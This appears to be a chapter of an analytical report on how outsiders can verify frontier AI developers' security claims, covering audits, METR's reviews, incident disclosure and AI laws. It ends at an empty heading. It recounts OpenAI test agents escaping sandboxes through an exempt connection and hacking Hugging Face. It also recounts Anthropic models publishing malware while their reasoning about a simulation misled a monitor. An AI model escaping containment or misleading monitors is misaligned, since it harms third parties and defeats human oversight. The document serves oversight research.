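Checking whether controls operate requires inside access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Model theft falls under one of the four kinds of risk they want audits to cover. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, so they have an interest in seeing more audits.

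They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the overall risk. A developer might protect its customer service well but leave the storage for its weights exposed. At Anthropic, the biological-weapons filters were switched off for tens of thousands of contractors. An auditor who tested the filters only on ordinary customers' conversations could have missed this and reported that they worked.

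The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which reflect how much a reader can rely on the conclusion:

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the audit could detect | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Models to test, written statements from the company, a few internal documents | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
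| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Security documents, past incidents, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of results, basic failures of security controls | Sophisticated fraud, hidden systems, problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
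| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, records that reveal tampering, and buildings inspected at short notice | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a developer has a research server with a copy of the weights and no two-party approval. At AAL-1, an auditor who relies on the company's own description of its systems won't learn about the server. At AAL-2, the auditor finds it only if it is in the sample. An AAL-3 auditor may look anywhere and has detailed accounts of what the company's computers are doing, so an unexplained machine should stand out. AAL-4 allows for managers hiding the server. It includes surprise inspections, several audit teams that the company didn't choose, and rewards for employees who report thefts or unaccounted computers.

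Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Some recent assessments had already reached AAL-1. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. Even several million dollars is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so money alone doesn't explain the lack of audits at the two highest levels.

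A company could advertise an AAL-1 audit as "independent verification", and readers might assume the audit was much more thorough than it was. The level therefore needs to appear next to the conclusion. An expiry condition should appear there too, because Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. For instance, an audit of a company's egress limits should lapse when the company opens a new fast route between data centers.

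They also suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it is hiding, as financial auditors may do. A developer could still keep its research server secret, but it would no longer get a clean opinion.

### Independence and payment

Auditors usually depend on the companies they audit for their income. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would also have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

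METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Working without payment removes the most obvious reason to be lenient with a developer. But METR can't do this work without access, and a company could give less access to a reviewer it found too harsh.

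Personal ties can also affect a reviewer's judgment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

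The objection to reviewers with personal ties to developers is fair, but these ties exist partly because few people understand the most advanced models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know each other. A reviewer with no connections to the field might also be easier to mislead. Readers can give more weight to a connected reviewer's criticism than to their praise, since friendship would probably bias the reviewer toward praise.

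### METR's review of October 2026

METR's reviews include criticism as well as praise. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic for its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discussed the redactions as well as the argument. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with an account of the differences so that readers can see whether it softened its criticism.

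The October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had argued in its August Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". By the auditing proposal's standards, the review is closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

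The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An assessment that would probably have concluded "low" whether the risk was low or high has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so its conclusion should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk.

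The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions may have been justified, but they made the company look better than the full text did. Hiding six caveats to the same report's list of ten security controls may have the same effect.

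METR's review did not certify that Anthropic's weights are safe from theft. The section it assessed takes up more than 60 pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), but the section's entry on model weight security fills less than one page. That entry is in an appendix on monitoring, among the measures for blocking harmful actions. METR's reason for thinking the risk low also doesn't apply to theft. Limited abilities may keep a misbehaving model from doing much damage, but they don't make its weights harder to copy.

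### Vetoes and redactions

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing, and that they made minor edits to wording and method after its comments but didn't change their conclusions. Since Anthropic allowed harsh criticism to appear, the veto gives readers little reason to doubt this particular review.

When no review appears, readers still can't tell whether nobody examined the company or the company used its veto to block the result. As with attack tests, a company could also allow only the most favorable of several reviews to be published. Announcing each review when it starts would solve both problems.

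In November METR published a much deeper study under different terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic shared extensive internal data for it. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

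METR had more evidence in November than in October, but it could show readers less of it. Its contract partly made up for this by letting METR say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions depend on evidence they can't check.

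Deeper access also led to a disagreement that outsiders without it probably couldn't have identified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such disagreements matter for security because a company that decides its model hasn't reached a threshold also decides that it doesn't yet need the protections tied to that threshold.

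Anthropic's reason for the November redactions would justify much less secrecy in a review of weight security. A competitor couldn't build a better model by learning what share of Anthropic's servers has an egress limit. To justify redacting that figure, Anthropic would need to argue that it helps thieves, and a reviewer who had seen it could say whether that was plausible.

### Evaluators inside the company

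In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

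Anthropic can't veto what the six-member METR team publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers of a published review could therefore learn that a problem exists without getting enough detail to judge how serious it is.

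Embedded evaluators can notice things that a visiting auditor would miss. If engineers often bypass two-party approval at night, that won't appear in a policy document, but someone who works in the same office for months may hear about it. Evaluators can also ask to see the original record instead of accepting a summary. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

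Reviewers with inside access also create a security risk, because they become insiders. In the earlier example of 100 people with access to the weights, adding six evaluators would raise the chance that the group includes a thief from 9.5 percent to 10.1 percent. The developer can avoid this small increase, since an evaluator can check who has opened the weights without being able to open them. Theft of a reviewer's notes may be a bigger danger, because a reviewer that works with several developers collects secrets from all of them, and one break-in could expose more than one company.

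Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions such as monitored devices, work on the company's premises, and dividing an audit so that no one reviewer sees everything. Anthropic follows part of this advice by supplying METR's team with equipment and workspace. But a company could use its own equipment to see what the evaluators are investigating. Brundage and colleagues want model tests to be set up so that the company can't watch or influence them. An evaluator looking for a hidden server would need similar privacy, because otherwise the company could move the server first.

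Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is too generous, because supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't dismiss them. Gyges objected in September that METR would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. The October terms on publication help, but they don't let METR order the company to fix anything. Six people also can't watch all of a large developer's work.

Anthropic says that evaluators should neither own shares in a company they assess nor depend on it financially or operationally, but the industry has no common standard for independence. It is unclear how disputes over redactions will end, or whether embedded evaluators will examine how developers protect model weights.

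Other developers may choose much weaker arrangements. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a review of a few weeks might fulfill it. METR has worked with several developers before, but on a trial basis. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but METR did not design the exercise to hold them firmly to account.

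### The missing review of weight security

No outsider appears to have published a review devoted to the security of model weights at any leading developer. The closest is probably a three-week exercise in which one METR employee attacked Anthropic's systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. As with the bank tests, finding problems suggests that the exercise was serious. But it covered only some of those systems and didn't test whether a criminal or an employee could copy the weights.

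A developer could fill this gap without publishing any details of its defenses that it now keeps secret. It could show a reviewer the full list of controls, the exceptions and the latest attack tests. It could then let the reviewer publish which of RAND's attacker classes the current protections would probably stop, whether that judgment depends on redacted evidence, and which systems the reviewer did not see. For Anthropic, the reviewer could also say whether any of the six hidden caveats would let a criminal group or an engineer with server access copy the weights.

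## What incidents reveal about stated protections

Anyone can study what happened when one of a developer's protections failed, even if no review of its weight security has been published. A real incident, unlike an attack test with an agreed scope, can start anywhere, including on a system that nobody thought to test.

Five questions help a reader judge a developer's protections from an incident:

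- Which stated control should have stopped or caught it, and did that control cover the system where it happened?
- Who noticed it first?
- How long did it last before anyone noticed, and how much longer before anyone stopped it?
- When did the developer tell the public?
- What did the developer change afterwards?

After an incident, a company can make itself look good by publishing a long list of improvements. It has less room to do so when reporting who noticed the incident and how long that took, because victims and outside researchers often have their own records of the dates.

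### The record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public since. The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, happened after Meta began sending the weights to approved researchers, so it didn't test whether a thief could break in.

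Some events can be mistaken for weight theft. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation" of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can copy some of the other model's abilities but doesn't give the imitator its weights. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a few people in a private online chat had used Anthropic's Mythos without permission, which isn't weight theft either.

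Unless the thief publishes the weights, the public will hear about a theft only if the developer detects it and somebody then reveals it. The developer may not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If it does notice, it has reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could drive away customers, bring lawsuits and encourage other thieves.

Suppose that developers detect half of all thefts and that one in five of those becomes public. Each theft then has a 10 percent chance of becoming known, and five thefts would all stay secret 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A reader who initially considered five thefts and no thefts equally likely, and then heard of none, should raise the chance of no thefts only from 50 to 63 percent. These figures are invented, but less serious incidents show that developers sometimes fail to notice a problem for months and don't disclose everything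 they find.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In early 2023, an intruder stole details of OpenAI's AI designs from an online forum where staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach that April. The public found out from the *New York Times* more than a year later, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The intruder apparently didn't reach training data, algorithms or customers' data.

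Outsiders know little about who noticed the intruder, how long the access lasted or what OpenAI changed, so the incident is poor evidence about any particular control. It is good evidence about disclosure, because for months a customer checking OpenAI's public record would have found no sign of the intrusion.

The silence can be defended, since no customer needed to change a password and an announcement might have told the intruder how much OpenAI knew. But the stolen details could matter to the security of the weights. RAND pointed out that someone who steals weights also needs to know the model's architecture, and staff discussing designs might well mention it.

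### OpenAI's test agents

The 2026 cases below tested isolation, monitoring and the response to alarms, all of which developers also use to protect weights. None of the cases involved stolen weights.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. They got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report give this sequence:

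| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees some of this | Leaders handling the July 5 incident still don't know about the agents' messages |
| June 27 | An alarm detects scanning of the internal network | Staff trace it to a test but advise that the test needn't stop |
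| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that an internal service has been taken over | Shuts the service down, closes the known routes and resumes tests on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Doesn't notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | Asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alarm detects unusual activity involving internal accounts | Begins stopping the tests |
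| July 20 and 21 | Investigators connect the agents to the break-in | Tells Hugging Face, then the public |

OpenAI had tested the sandbox meant to contain the agents but had deliberately left one exception, a connection to an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. A thief could use an exempt connection in the same way to get around a limit on copying model weights.

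OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, so OpenAI could have truthfully described its monitoring as extensive the day before the break-in, even though it did not cover these tests.

An alarm worked on June 27, so the gap in monitoring doesn't explain what happened that day. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff linked the scanning to a test in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages. They had most of the important facts two weeks before the break-in but let the test continue. On July 5, the leaders of the response still didn't understand the messages' significance. The weak point was the step between noticing a problem and stopping it, and a list of monitoring tools doesn't cover that step.

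OpenAI's time to detection depends on the starting date. The July 19 alarm came 8 days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but 54 days after agents first reached the internet without permission. A company could make its detection look faster by reporting only the 8-day figure.

Even then, the alarm concerned activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, largely with its own AI. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

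OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

One of OpenAI's changes addresses that problem. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June 27 alarm was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alarm as severe enough. OpenAI could let outsiders judge whether the rule works by publishing how many such alerts it receives and how many lead to a pause in time.

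### What outsiders added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI told the public about the incident two days after the July 19 alarm and published its technical report five weeks later, much faster than it had dealt with the earlier warnings. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Only "should have" is an admission of a mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the "could have" wording.

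In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from May 13. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that catching the activity in May could have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI replied that its report had already disclosed the May 13 event and that it had privately told Hugging Face about his findings.

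Both accounts are partly right. The report mentions that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but researchers said the probing seemed to go further. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July incident, so catching it might have helped only by alerting OpenAI to what its agents were doing.

More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. One involved RubyGems, a public library of software. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realized their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. Even an honest company's disclosures will leave out incidents it hasn't noticed.

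An independent review filled only part of the gap. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they concentrated on July 7 to 13, so outsiders still depend mainly on OpenAI to explain why warnings in May and June had no effect. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its response.

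### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar failures. On July 23 it began reviewing about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and on July 30 it reported three incidents. An outside company had built the tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 systems installed it.

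In a September letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. He wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic started looking two days after a competitor announced a similar problem, which supports his point.

The true delay was longer. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that its first search had missed a group of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

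Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search, but it would still miss any incident that the filter didn't pick out.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents reported in July consisted of six test runs. A random 1 percent sample of the 141,000 transcripts would have had a 6 percent chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10 percent sample would have missed all of them more than half the time.

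In August Anthropic described the incidents as partly "a failure of operational security", but also wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor". Both statements can be true if "internal" excludes environments run by suppliers. The second could still mislead a hurried reader, because Anthropic was responsible for monitoring its own unreleased models wherever they ran. It admitted in the same post that its monitoring had missed tests, especially those run by outside companies.

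Anthropic later withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After more study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims. Anthropic said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The early report was a useful warning even though it was a poor source on what caused them.

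Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably, but a monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case because the model's repeated claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. A company interested only in appearances could have published only the first result.

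Casar also objected that Anthropic was withholding the logs. The company had told him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented all three incidents, and nobody outside the company could test that claim. Anthropic has since released the transcript of the most serious incident and agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Outsiders can examine the released transcript themselves, but they will have to rely on METR for the rest.

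### Eleven months without filters or a record

A setting meant only for internal use turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, and the record of what they would have flagged, for its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web puts the number of unfiltered exchanges at around 133 million, or roughly 400,000 a day.

Companies often use several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. If filters fail on 1 percent of the routes to a model and logging independently fails on 1 percent, both fail on only one route in 10,000. If a single setting controls both, they fail together on one route in 100. A reader told of "multiple layers" still needs to know whether one mistake, or one administrator, can turn them all off.

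Anthropic could have found this gap with a simple program that sent a forbidden test question through each route to the models every day and checked that the filters blocked and recorded it. The missing block on the contractors' route would probably have shown up on the first day.

Without the record, Anthropic had to search the original conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from other people's deliberate attempts to test the models, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

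This is reasonable evidence that nothing terrible happened, but reading flagged conversations can reveal only false alarms, not how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate that number by mixing known harmful examples in with ordinary ones and counting how many it flags.

In February 2026, with the filters still off, Anthropic published a Risk Report that rated the relevant risk "very low". Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. In August, four months after closing the gap, it told the public about the gap and corrected the rating to "low". The February report shows that a company can publish a mistaken assessment in good faith because the people writing it don't know that a control is off.

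Anthropic drew a similar lesson. It wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### The reporting paradox

A developer that looks for failures and publishes them can seem less safe than one that doesn't look. Suppose two developers each have ten serious failures in a year. One finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds one and publishes it. Someone who counts published failures will think the first is eight times worse, although it has only two undiscovered failures and the second has nine.

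Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered Anthropic's August report, in which the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it was less certain. A company that had never examined its tests would have had less reason to change its rating.

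Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to do so, and Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests. But when The Next Web covered the filter gap in August, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Competitors may have had no similar gap, not looked for one, or found one and not disclosed it.

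Critics give developers credit for disclosing incidents but still question their protections. Zvi thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. But he questioned Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model, since the company had overlooked real break-ins during its own tests until OpenAI's announcement.

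Even Anthropic doesn't publish everything. It asked Claude to review a draft of the August report for omissions, and Claude criticized the company for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' behavior. Claude argued that the company could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but readers can't tell how much the missing incident would change their view.

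Some failures are easier to admit than others. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency two days after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the incident as one that "doubles as an advertisement" for the company's models, because it showed how capable they were. A company would get no such benefit from admitting that a wrong setting had turned off a filter for eleven months. Admitting a dull and embarrassing failure is therefore better evidence of honesty than admitting a spectacular one.

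The law may not resolve the paradox. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that attack.

Recording who noticed each incident first is more informative than counting incidents, though it is also biased. Outsiders raised the alarm about Linwei Ding, the contractors' API key and the RubyGems activity. But companies can keep quiet about problems they find themselves, while outsiders may publish what they find, so the public record probably makes developers look worse at detection than they are.

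A developer can escape much of the paradox by publishing how it searched as well as what it found. When one company reveals a failure, customers and regulators can ask the others whether they looked for the same thing, how many records they checked and whether the search would have found a planted example. Any company can say "We know of no such incidents" without looking. An answer such as "We searched all our test records from this year, found none, and detected 19 of the 20 examples we had planted" would be real evidence, and it wouldn't reveal how the company's defenses work.

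## Legal duties and penalties for false claims

A developer risks little by making a false statement about its security if nobody can check it. The law can increase that risk by making false claims more likely to be discovered and penalizing them more heavily. Suppose that two-party approval works on every route to the weights at 100 developers and fails on at least one route at another 100. With no penalty for lying, 90 of the first group and 80 of the second announce that two people must approve every access. The announcement raises a reader's estimate that the control works from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If a regulator inspects access records and fines liars heavily, perhaps 85 of the first group and 20 of the second still make the announcement. It then raises the reader's estimate from 50 percent to 81 percent.

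The size of the penalty matters as well as the chance of discovery. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and a 10 percent chance of getting caught would face an expected penalty of $100,000 under California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Under the European Union's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million, the expected penalty would be $30 million. Lost customers would add to both figures, but a company could treat California's penalty as a business expense.

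### What the three laws require

California and New York have each passed a law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. California's is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, and New York's is *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), which amends the state's RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. The Code's chapter on safety and security (European Commission, 2025) covers model weights.

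| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the framework duty starts above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models; the Code applies to those that sign it |
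| What the public gets | A framework describing how the developer secures its weights | The same, "in detail" | A summary, only if necessary to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What the government gets | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | A report on each model, including its security |
| Minimum security | None | None | The Code lists objectives and measures |
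| Outside security test | No | No | Only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 5 days for weight theft |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for staff who manage serious risks | None in the act | EU whistleblower directive; the Code encourages a ban on retaliation |
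| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Commission able to enforce since August 2, 2026 |

### A duty to describe security, with no minimum

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't define "unreleased", but it probably means weights that the developer hasn't published for download, including those of a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers.

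A developer could comply with the law by accurately describing weak security. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The plan must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess its protections, but a company that uses none can say so.

The law is stricter about honesty. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, or about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban exempts a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. When Anthropic rated a risk "very low" in February 2026, it didn't know that its biological-weapons filters were off for contractors. A dispute over that statement would probably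 depend on whether it was reasonable for Anthropic not to have checked the filters. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to test a control before describing it.

SB 53 lets developers redact required documents to protect trade secrets and security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Readers can't see the redacted text, but an investigator could later check whether it contradicted the public version.

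New York's law is nearly a copy of California's, but it requires developers' frameworks to describe security "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further disclosure requirements, so it could specify what "in detail" means. Requiring every developer to publish what share of the machines holding its model weights have a limit on outbound data would help outsiders more than another general description.

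Negotiations weakened the final New York law, which dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum penalties had been $10 million and $30 million, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original law on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. IAPP also reports that a White House order seeks to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits, so neither state's law is entirely secure.

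### Europe's more specific Code

The Code comes closest to a minimum standard for weights. Each company that signs must name the attackers it intends to stop, and the list must include insiders and capable criminals. The Code describes the criminals as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, almost exactly RAND's OC3. Its measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
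- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights
- a review at least every six months of which people and programs have access
- periodic tests of employees' integrity

The register would help find the forgotten server that an auditor's sample misses. But several other measures, including confidential computing and attack tests, apply only "as appropriate". A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase in protections as its models improve. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

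The Code's definition of insider threats includes disgruntled employees, senior researchers and senior management. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Anthropic among the signatories, yet the company's published security standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders. Perhaps Anthropic gave European regulators a broader goal than it published, or thinks the Code lets it phase in protection against these insiders. The public can't tell which, because the Code doesn't require companies to publish the goal.

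A signatory must normally have independent experts evaluate its models, but it needs an outside security review only if its own expertise is inadequate. A company with weak security may misjudge whether its expertise is adequate.

### Thefts that developers don't have to report

In both American laws, the theft of model weights counts as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A separate category covers catastrophic harm, including more than $1 billion of property damage. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a model and studied it quietly, the developer generally wouldn't have to tell either state, and the authorities would lose the chance to prepare before anyone was hurt.

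New York's rule was originally better. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the first version gave unauthorized access to weights as an example of a reportable event if the access suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The Code also lists weight theft as a serious security breach, even if no one is injured, and the developer must send a first report within five days of learning about it.

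All these deadlines start only once somebody notices the incident, so meeting every one is weak evidence of good detection. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway and now supports a stricter law.

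### Employees as a source of evidence

An employee may be the only person who knows that a published claim is false. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing covered employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific, substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

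These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They probably cover the head of security, but may not cover a researcher who notices colleagues skipping the second approval. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. The new provision doesn't mention contractors, who may see failures that permanent staff miss. It also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

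The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes both. They may be more useful than another policy document because the developer's communications staff don't control what people submit.

### First disputes with AI developers

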